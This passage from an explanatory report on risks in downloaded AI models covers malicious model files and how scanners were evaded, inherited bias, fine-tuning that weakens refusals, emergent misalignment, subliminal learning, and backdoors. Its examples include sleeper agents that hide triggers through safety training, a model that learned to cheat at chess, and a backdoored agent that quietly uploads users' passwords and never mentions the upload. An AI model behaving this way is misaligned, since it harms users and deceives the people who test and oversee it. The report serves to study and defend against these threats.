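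A check therefore applies only to the version checked. A user can tell the loading software to fetch one specific version, and Nguyen and colleagues note that Hugging Face's documentation recommends this. The hospital would then keep the template it had tested, even if the uploader later changed it. It would also miss corrections until someone tested a newer version.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, which probably underestimates how common malicious models are. Malspark's published tool looks for unexpected data and suspicious instructions in GGUF files, and an attacker may use other methods. The count also excludes repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake OpenAI one. Earlier researchers who monitored the Hub for three months found 91 malicious models, according to Digregorio and colleagues. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026)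 found planted malicious code in 27 of 972,546 apps on three platforms, or about one in 36,000. These figures suggest that malicious uploads are rare, though a user who seeks out uncensored models from new accounts runs a higher risk than average.

Because malicious files are so rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1 percent of good repositories, it would raise nearly 33,000 false alarms across the Hub. Even if it also caught all five malicious repositories, more than 99.9 percent of its alarms would be false.

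### How well scanners work

Most scanners for pickle files read the file without running it, note which functions it would import, and compare them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. Checking against a list of safe functions catches more attacks, but it also flags harmless files that import functions not on the list.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner called DITTO to identify what a file does with each function. It follows the loading process step by step, recording risky operations instead of carrying them out. A language model is then used to classify the file from this record as either rebuilding a network or doing something else. The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 benign files and 92 malicious ones. The numbers of malicious files caught by the existing scanners are calculated from the rates the researchers published.

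| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files caught, of 92 | False alarms among benign files scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 76 | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 84 | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 82 | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 92 | 0.7% |

Fickling flagged almost everything, so its high detection rate means little by itself. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected every malicious file it managed to scan, but it failed to scan eight others.

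DITTO's perfect detection was measured in its developers' own test, which includes two attacks they designed. The result also depends on which language model DITTO uses. It missed 24 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the usual one, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker might write text into a file to mislead the language model. DITTO caught this attack the one time the researchers tried it, but one trial is little evidence of how it would do against a determined attacker. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the others.

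False alarms are common in practice too. Qin and colleagues collected popular pickle files, 21 of which Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Developers who have seen harmless models flagged have some reason to ignore the next warning, which may partly explain why flagged models appear in so much public code.

Attackers can also design files to get past a particular scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded them. The uploader had deliberately damaged the pickle files. PickleScan reported an error when it reached the damaged part but didn't flag the dangerous functions, which would have run before that point when someone loaded the file. The models apparently stayed on the Hub for more than eight months. Hugging Face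 removed them and improved the scanner.

A scanner may also have no rules for a model's format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the flaws they had found. Two were in the skops format, which none of Hugging Face's four scanners supported. The scanners reported no problem or didn't recognise the files as models, and Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe". A label such as "not scanned" would have been more accurate. Hugging Face also labelled a harmless Keras model with a small custom function "Unsafe".

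### Restricted loading and isolation

A restricted loader has a list of permitted functions. If a file calls any other function, the loader stops before that function can run, without trying to determine the file's purpose. PyTorch's `weights_only` option works this way. The user doesn't have to interpret a warning, but some benign models won't load. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research loader with a more flexible list, rejected 51 of 252 benign models (20.2 percent), including 36 of the 51 YOLO models in the test.

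That rate is lower than PickleScan's 28.7 percent, though the two figures come from different sets of files. A developer can ignore a scanner's warning and load the model anyway, but if a restricted loader rejects a model, the developer has to convert it, find another or turn the restriction off. Turning the restriction off is easiest, but it removes the protection. Restricted loaders can also have flaws, as those in Keras and skops did, so users need to keep them up to date.

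Isolation limits what malicious code can reach if it runs. The hospital could load the model on a separate computer, or in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), with no internet connection, patient records or saved passwords. The fake OpenAI script would then have failed, because it had to download the malware before it could steal anything. Isolation works the same way for pickle files, custom code and altered templates, and it doesn't depend on anyone having seen the attack before. It takes effort to set up, and a clinical assistant must eventually receive patients' details to be useful, but the hospital can still block its outside connections at that stage.

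None of these studies measured how often isolation fails, so it can't be compared numerically with the scanners. Isolation is also more useful as a barrier than as a test. HiddenLayer found that the malware in the fake OpenAI repository checked for signs of a virtual machine, a common way to avoid detection by researchers. A file that does nothing suspicious during an hour in isolation may behave differently on a doctor's laptop, so the hospital should keep the restrictions for as long as it uses the model.

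## Which defects pass from a parent model to its descendants?

A model can give bad answers because of its weights even if its files contain no malicious code. Fine-tuning leaves most of a parent's learned features in place, so a child often inherits its parent's biases. But ordinary fine-tuning can make the child less likely to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad examples in one subject can make its answers worse in others. Attackers can also plant backdoors that survive fine-tuning, but most inherited faults are accidental.

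### Why a child keeps its parent's features

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain inheritance with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training changes each weight as follows:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

If an input is zero in every new example, its weight never changes.

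Suppose a parent model detects tuberculosis from two inputs: a shadow on the lung, with weight 2, and a label that portable scanners print in the corner of the X-ray, with weight 3. The label predicted tuberculosis in the original data because the hospital used portable scanners for its sickest patients. A hospital group then fine-tunes the model on X-rays from a fixed scanner, which prints no label. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an error of 0.4 on an X-ray that shows a shadow, the shadow's weight changes by 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, while the label's weight changes by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0 because the label is absent. The child model does well on the group's own X-rays, but on an X-ray from a portable scanner, the label still adds 3 to the score. If the model is a logistic classifier, as is usual, this multiplies the estimated odds of tuberculosis by about 20.

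Real networks aren't linear, so Salman and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a parent model on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it for other tasks with photographs that had no squares. On each task, adding the square to a test photograph caused more mistakes in these models than in models with a clean parent. Fine-tuning only the last layer takes less computation than fine-tuning every layer, but it preserved more of the bias.

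A model can inherit a bias that nobody deliberately planted in its parent. Models trained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with its "tennis ball" class. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs, has no tennis balls. Yet when researchers put a yellow circle on CIFAR-10 photographs, models fine-tuned from an ImageNet parent shifted their answers towards particular classes, while models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not.

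A user can sometimes remove an inherited bias by fine-tuning on better data. Adding the yellow square at random to photographs of every class worked when fine-tuning changed all the layers, but not when it changed only the last. A face classifier whose parent associated men with old age kept that association after fine-tuning on a balanced set of men and women. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), however, found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct inherited bias, often with little loss of accuracy. Fine-tuned models can even be less biased than models trained from scratch. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that they relied slightly less on where an object appeared in a picture. But the hospital group can only correct a bias it knows about, and it has no reason to look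 for a scanner label that never appears in its own X-rays.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave early evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some of this training. They fine-tuned two chat models on popular collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses with the worst rating.

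| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | LLaVA-Instruct (pictures and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, Llama 2 gave about 53 harmful responses out of 330, up from one. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may overwrite the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Larger learning rates generally made the damage worse, so carelessly chosen settings may weaken a model's safety further.

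Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Training on Alpaca alone raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses to 31.8 percent. With 250 refusals added, the rate was 21.8 percent. With 1,000 it was 22.1 percent, still four times the original model's rate.

These models are now several generations old, but newer ones have shown related damage. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights separately on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of answers about bodily waste. Afterwards, 5.88 and 4.52 percent of the models' coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what a developer would want. These figures can't be compared with those of Qi and colleagues, who tested their models with harmful requests instead of ordinary questions.

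### Narrow training, broad damage

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity. Models trained on matched control data did not behave this way. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

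Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found a stronger one when they trained on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and they did so in every field. After training on bad advice about cars, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, which matters for the hospital group because its reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors. Text written by people was less harmful, causing broad misalignment only when fine-tuning left the model slightly incoherent or the parent was already slightly misaligned.

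*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data were misaligned in 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of their answers to questions outside those subjects. Such figures depend heavily on the scoring, which usually relies on another language model as judge. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, the misaligned share ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

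In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a more careful test, with 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. This is good evidence that the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, cause the misalignment. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways, so the hospital would learn little from a single score.

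Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on bad advice strengthened components of its internal activity, including one that corresponded to a "toxic persona", a character of the kind found in fiction or online abuse. Strengthening this component made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination from a pre-training collection. If this account is right, the parent already contains the components behind the bad behaviour, and fine-tuning makes them more active. Other accounts emphasise properties of the training process, or what the training data imply about the author's intentions. Domingues and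 colleagues point out that each account rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

The evidence on remedies is also mixed. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice recovered with only 40 good examples and then seemed immune to further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice misaligned the model again. According to Domingues and colleagues, methods that constrain fine-tuning reduce misalignment but don't eliminate it. Some remedies only hide the misalignment, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains the right cue.

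Rao and colleagues also gave their models a standard test of harmful requests and found no strong sign of the misalignment. Emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to innocent questions, so a hospital that checked only whether its medical model refused harmful requests could miss it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a fault from another model's outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can happen even when the outputs appear unrelated to the fault, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the numbers alone. The student began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

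More serious traits can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. In another experiment, part of a backdoor passed to the student through numbers.

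A small example shows why a shared base model matters. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its numerical answers depend on a + 2b, while its preference for owls depends on a. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 2 and b by 1, so its numerical answer rises by 4. The student starts from the original weights and is trained to match that answer. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error and the weight's effect on the answer. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises a by 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.4 and b by 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8. Because a has risen, the student's preference for owls is slightly stronger, although it was trained only on numbers. In a model with a different starting point, a might have no effect on the preference for owls, and training on the same numbers could leave that preference unchanged.

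For a large model, let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, J the matrix of how strongly each weight affects the outputs in the training data, and η the learning rate. For small changes, the student's first step is ηJᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the teacher and student have different base models, J differs between them and the guarantee no longer holds.

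*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the first training step, and later steps may not move the student towards the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that the pull towards the teacher stayed weak but positive throughout training in a small network for handwritten digits.

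Experiments mostly suggest that a shared base matters, though it isn't strictly necessary. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different models. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97 percent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared base no longer gave a consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for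 every possible next word, which contain much more information than the words themselves.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used number lists to raise a Qwen model's rate of naming the wolf from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. The rate was only 12.9 percent when they removed the standing instruction used in training. They found no effect when fine-tuning changed all the weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo did, so the LoRA adapter can't be the whole explanation.

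The `base_model` field can't be used to record a teacher model. A useful lineage record would list every model that generated training data, and that model's parent, because the risk is highest when teacher and student share a parent. Removing suspicious words from the data isn't enough, since the number lists contained none.

### What quantisation does to safety

Quantisation changes every weight slightly, and its effects on safety vary from model to model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree on whether it makes chat models safer or less safe.

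Quantization can change individual models' refusal rates substantially even when the average barely moves. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often small models refused 250 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 18.6 percent at 16 bits, 19.6 percent at 8 bits and 19.1 percent at 4 bits. But at 4 bits, one Qwen model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2. For the clinic, such a rise could mean the model won't answer a doctor's question about a fatal overdose. These figures don't measure how often the models complied with harmful requests.

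*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) does measure compliance, but for compression of the working memory a model keeps during a conversation. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B refused 33.4 percent of 320 harmful requests, close to its original 35.6 percent. However, it complied with 20.2 percent of the requests it had refused before compression, losing about 23 refusals and gaining about 16 new ones. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.4 percent of its refusals at 4 bits but 91.8 percent at 2 bits.

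The clinic therefore needs to test the 4-bit copy it will run and compare each of its answers with the original model's. The average score could stay the same even if the copy starts failing on the few questions that matter most.

### Models published without safeguards

Some publishers remove a model's refusals on purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", all terms for models with their safeguards removed. That is roughly 0.2 percent of the models on the platform, and the count excludes any that their publishers didn't tag this way.

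Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether a model breaks this rule merely by lacking safeguards. In early October the company removed a version of the GLM-5.3 language model marketed for offensive hacking, but other models advertised for similar purposes stayed up. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one.

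The developer of one removal tool says it simply turns a model into "an answering machine", and providers of such tools point out that a model without safeguards won't necessarily be used to do harm. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replies that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is different. His argument seems stronger for models with serious hacking ability. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

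Uncensored models can also become parents. If the volunteer built the German model on one, fine-tuning on ordinary German text would be unlikely to restore its refusals. The German model's page might not mention the missing safeguards, so the hospital should check the tags of every ancestor it can identify.

### What a test of the parent shows

A defect found in the parent is a good reason to suspect the child. If the base model reacts to scanner labels, the hospital should assume that the medical model does too until a test shows otherwise. If the parent passes a test, that is much weaker evidence that the child would pass. Llama 2 gave the worst kind of response to almost none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, and to about one in six afterwards. Testing the parent also can't reveal a trait that the child learned from a different teacher, or one that quantisation introduced.

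Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a parent model's internal activity while reading a question could help predict how well a narrowly fine-tuned child would answer it. Such predictions may eventually help an author decide what to test first, but they don't replace testing the child.

Repeating the parent's tests on the child can take little effort. At the failure rate Qi and colleagues measured for Llama 2 after training on Alpaca, 30 randomly chosen harmful requests would have more than a 99 percent chance of exposing the problem. The hospital should also test ordinary questions from outside medicine, since emergent misalignment appears there. Rare faults take far more work to find. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 1,000, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 answers.

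## Can a user detect behaviour deliberately hidden in the weights?

A user can find some hidden behaviour, but no existing test can show that a model has none. Whoever plants a backdoor chooses its trigger and can pick one that testers are unlikely to try. Detectors have found most of the backdoors in their inventors' experiments, but attackers who knew how one detector worked evaded it. For a few simple kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can exist.

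Scanners for malicious files can't detect a backdoor in the weights. Unlike an inherited bias, a backdoor is planted by someone who wants the user's tests to miss it.

### Stop signs with a yellow sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early and precise definition of the threat. A user gets a network from someone else, measures its accuracy on examples the supplier has never seen, and accepts it if the accuracy reaches a target. The attacker therefore needs a network that reaches the target on ordinary inputs but gives different answers from an honestly trained network whenever the input contains the trigger.

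Their first backdoored networks classified handwritten digits, and in the simplest version the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of the image. When the pixel was present, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99 percent of the time. On images without the pixel, its error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network with no backdoor.

The researchers then built networks that find traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, which made the network read a stop sign as a speed limit. They tried three stickers and built a separate network for each.

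| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ordinary signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | n/a | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

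The averages would satisfy most users, but the second row shows that all three backdoored networks had become worse at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, by 12 points in the case of the bomb sticker. A user who compared accuracy on each class with that of a clean network could have noticed that something was wrong, though not what, and few users have a clean network to compare with.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

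The hospital group always modifies the models it downloads, so it might hope that fine-tuning would erase a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this by taking a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and adapting it to Swedish ones, which fall into five classes instead of three. They kept the early layers and retrained the last three from scratch on clean photographs.

The network adapted from the backdoored American one scored 74.9 percent on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7 percent of a network adapted from a clean one. When the signs carried the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, while the other network still scored 70.2 percent. Groups of neurons that had responded only to the sticker in the American network still did so in the Swedish one.

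The backdoor was therefore much weaker in the Swedish network. The American network had misread almost every sign that carried the sticker, while the Swedish one still got most of them right. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 25 percent, from a strengthened version of the backdoor. With that version, the Swedish network scored 45.1 percent on signs with the sticker, but it also scored only 68.3 percent on signs without it, so a user would have had more reason to reject it. The experiment left the early layers untouched, and retraining every layer might have removed more of the backdoor.

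### Unchecked files in the Caffe Model Zoo

Gu and colleagues also examined how easily someone could add a backdoored network to the Caffe Model Zoo, which then listed 39 models. Entries usually linked to a short GitHub page, which gave a link to the weights file and the file's hash, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does. Caffe's download script checked the downloaded file against this hash, but people who downloaded the file by hand could skip the check.

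The pages for 22 models gave no hash. The page for Network in Network, a well-known image model, gave a hash that didn't match the file. That page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but nobody had mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspect that the author updated the file and forgot to update the hash. The mistake was probably harmless, but it suggests that users would also have missed a deliberate substitution.

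A matching hash would have shown only that the file was the one described on the page. Anyone could edit the zoo's wiki, so an attacker could have added a backdoored model with a correct hash. Third-party programs could convert Caffe models for TensorFlow, Keras and several other frameworks, so a backdoored model could have spread well beyond Caffe's users. The paper recommends that repositories require digital signatures.

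### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a clever enough test could always expose a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

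"Undetectable" has an exact meaning in their work. Let T be any test that runs in a practical amount of time and either raises an alarm or doesn't. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such T, the following difference is negligible:

| Pr[T raises an alarm on a clean model] − Pr[T raises an alarm on a backdoored model] |

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks towards zero extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. A test that caught 95 percent of these backdoors would therefore also flag about 95 percent of clean models.

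The paper's two main theorems make different assumptions about what the tester can see. In one, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. This theorem shows that someone can add an undetectable backdoor to a model produced by any training method, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptographers believe they do. The trigger works as a digital signature, so without the key, finding even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ is as hard as forging a signature. But the theorem doesn't rule out detection by a tester who examines the weights and recognises the part of the network that checks signatures.

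The other theorem covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. Its main case is a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the right data but draws the "random" numbers from a source with a secret pattern. Detecting that pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and some modern encryption relies on the belief that these problems are hard. The paper gives a similar result for another one-layer network under a different assumption.

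Neither case resembles the hospital's language model, which has many layers, all of them trained. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), Choudhary and colleagues later extended undetectability to pre-trained image networks, and Bogdanov and colleagues proved it for a class of deeper networks, even against a tester with unlimited computing power. In all these cases, the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko argues that if an attacker instead installs a backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data, an analyst with the weights can reconstruct the trigger, because a trigger simple enough for a network to learn is also simple enough to reconstruct. That is encouraging for adapters made by ordinary fine-tuning, but a malicious author can use another method.

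The theorems also cover only tests run without the trigger. Once the attacker uses the backdoor, someone may notice the model's wrong output. For example, a loan officer may see that a bankrupt applicant has received a million-dollar loan.

### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

Users might clean every model without needing to know which ones have backdoors, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and credits it to Or Zamir, one of the inventors of the undetectable backdoors.

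One possible defence is smoothing, in which the defender adds small random changes to an input, runs the model on each version and averages the answers. If the trigger is a tiny change to the input, the random changes should mask it. The 2022 paper proves that this works when the defender's changes are much larger than the attacker's. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter it makes the model worse at its intended task. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt the answers for every input close to a chosen one, so averaging over nearby inputs returns the corrupted answer.

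Their own method recovers the correct answer without querying the model on the suspicious input or its neighbours. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 2 milligrams per kilogram. A backdoored model gives the right dose for most body weights but returns 1,400 milligrams for a 70-kilogram patient. The hospital can split 70 at random into two parts, such as 22 and 48, and query the model on each. The model returns 44 and 96, which add up to the correct dose of 140 milligrams. If the model is wrong for 5 percent of body weights, a random split has at most about a 10 percent chance of including a wrong answer. The hospital can repeat this with many splits and take the median total, which will almost certainly be right.

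This simplified example works because the correct dose is proportional to weight. The researchers prove similar results when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or what they call a Fourier-heavy function. The last group includes short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the inputs. The defender needs no access to the weights, and the proofs assume nothing about the model that the defender can't check. However, the proofs require the true answers to have a known and fairly simple structure. The method suits a dose calculator, but no one knows how to split a doctor's question about chest pain into two random questions whose answers add up to the right answer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

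Engineers have also tried to clean real networks directly, for example by retraining them on trusted data or removing suspicious neurons. TrojAI, a research programme funded by the US intelligence agencies, scored such attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after) / (accuracy before)

If cleaning cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100 to 10 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, the fidelity is the share of the backdoor's success removed times the share of accuracy kept, or 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That might be a good score in a competition, but the trigger would still work one time in ten. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that such methods reduce the danger but can't assure a defender that a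 model is clean.

Fine-tuning can't give that assurance either. The 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network, at about the same size, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves every weight unchanged. A user would probably notice this extreme case, because the network would never learn a new task. But language models have kept backdoors through training that did change their weights.

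### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to produce harmful text only when they saw a cue, such as a particular year in the prompt. These backdoors survived the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and training on human preferences. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

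Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict from a sleeper agent's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. But the researchers had built these models themselves and knew what the bad behaviour was. A user who downloads a model knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Newer methods are meant to work without that knowledge, and they differ mainly in how much access to the model the user needs.

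### Tests that only run the model

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a test for users who can only type prompts and read answers. The tester sends the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends each answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. The text drifts from the opening prompt towards the fine-tuning data, which in a backdoored model includes the trigger.

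They tried 20 opening questions on each of six backdoored language models with between 3 and 15 billion weights. The backdoors fell into 11 categories. The loop exposed five of the six models, while repeating the same question worked for only one of the 120 combinations of question and model. A single opening question had a 19.2 percent chance of exposing a backdoor, so the method depends on trying many. If every question had an independent 19.2 percent chance, 20 of them would expose a model 98.6 percent of the time. One model was never exposed, which suggests the chances weren't independent.

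Of the results the loop flagged, 92.0 percent were correct and two were false alarms. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and still exposed the same five models. But every model in the experiment had a backdoor, and the 92 percent figure would be much lower on a hub where nearly all models are clean. The backdoors also printed obviously malicious text. A tester might not notice if a medical model's hidden behaviour were to give a slightly wrong dose. Hasan and Hossain assume the attacker doesn't know about the loop, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against someone who had planned for it.

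In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested another way to expose a backdoor. They used an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on the user's computer. The agent worked properly until the computer's date reached 2026, after which it also uploaded the user's passwords when it carried out a request. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6 percent of requests with the trigger, and in the standard test the agent never mentioned the upload in its replies.

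The researchers ran the model at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. At the highest setting, the six backdoored versions attempted the upload on between 2.1 and 4.1 percent of ordinary requests, with no trigger present. Models trained the same way on clean data never did so in 12,000 tries. A tester needs the weights to do this, because many online services limit the temperature. The tester also needs a way to recognise a malicious command. The researchers searched for the exact command they had planted, which a real tester couldn't do.

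Some versions had gone through a second round of training that penalised uploads on ordinary requests, which is the closest the experiment came to simulating an attacker who prepares for the test. In the smaller model, this training cut the upload rate from 2.96 to 2.06 percent, which is still easy to detect with 1,000 requests.

### Tests that look inside

A tester who has the weights can also compare the suspect's internal activity with another model's. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's representations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a new prompt x and adds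 up the differences between their representations h over all the layers:

score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

In the experiment, the suspect model had a backdoor triggered by gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with that trigger scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and similar prompts that didn't set off the backdoor scored 3 above. A tester who hasn't guessed the trigger may therefore still notice that prompts about wizards score unusually high.

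Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on eight backdoored models from the Qwen, Llama and other families, and on models with other hidden behaviour, such as political censorship. For each model, they ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A reconstruction of a sleeper agent scored lowest.

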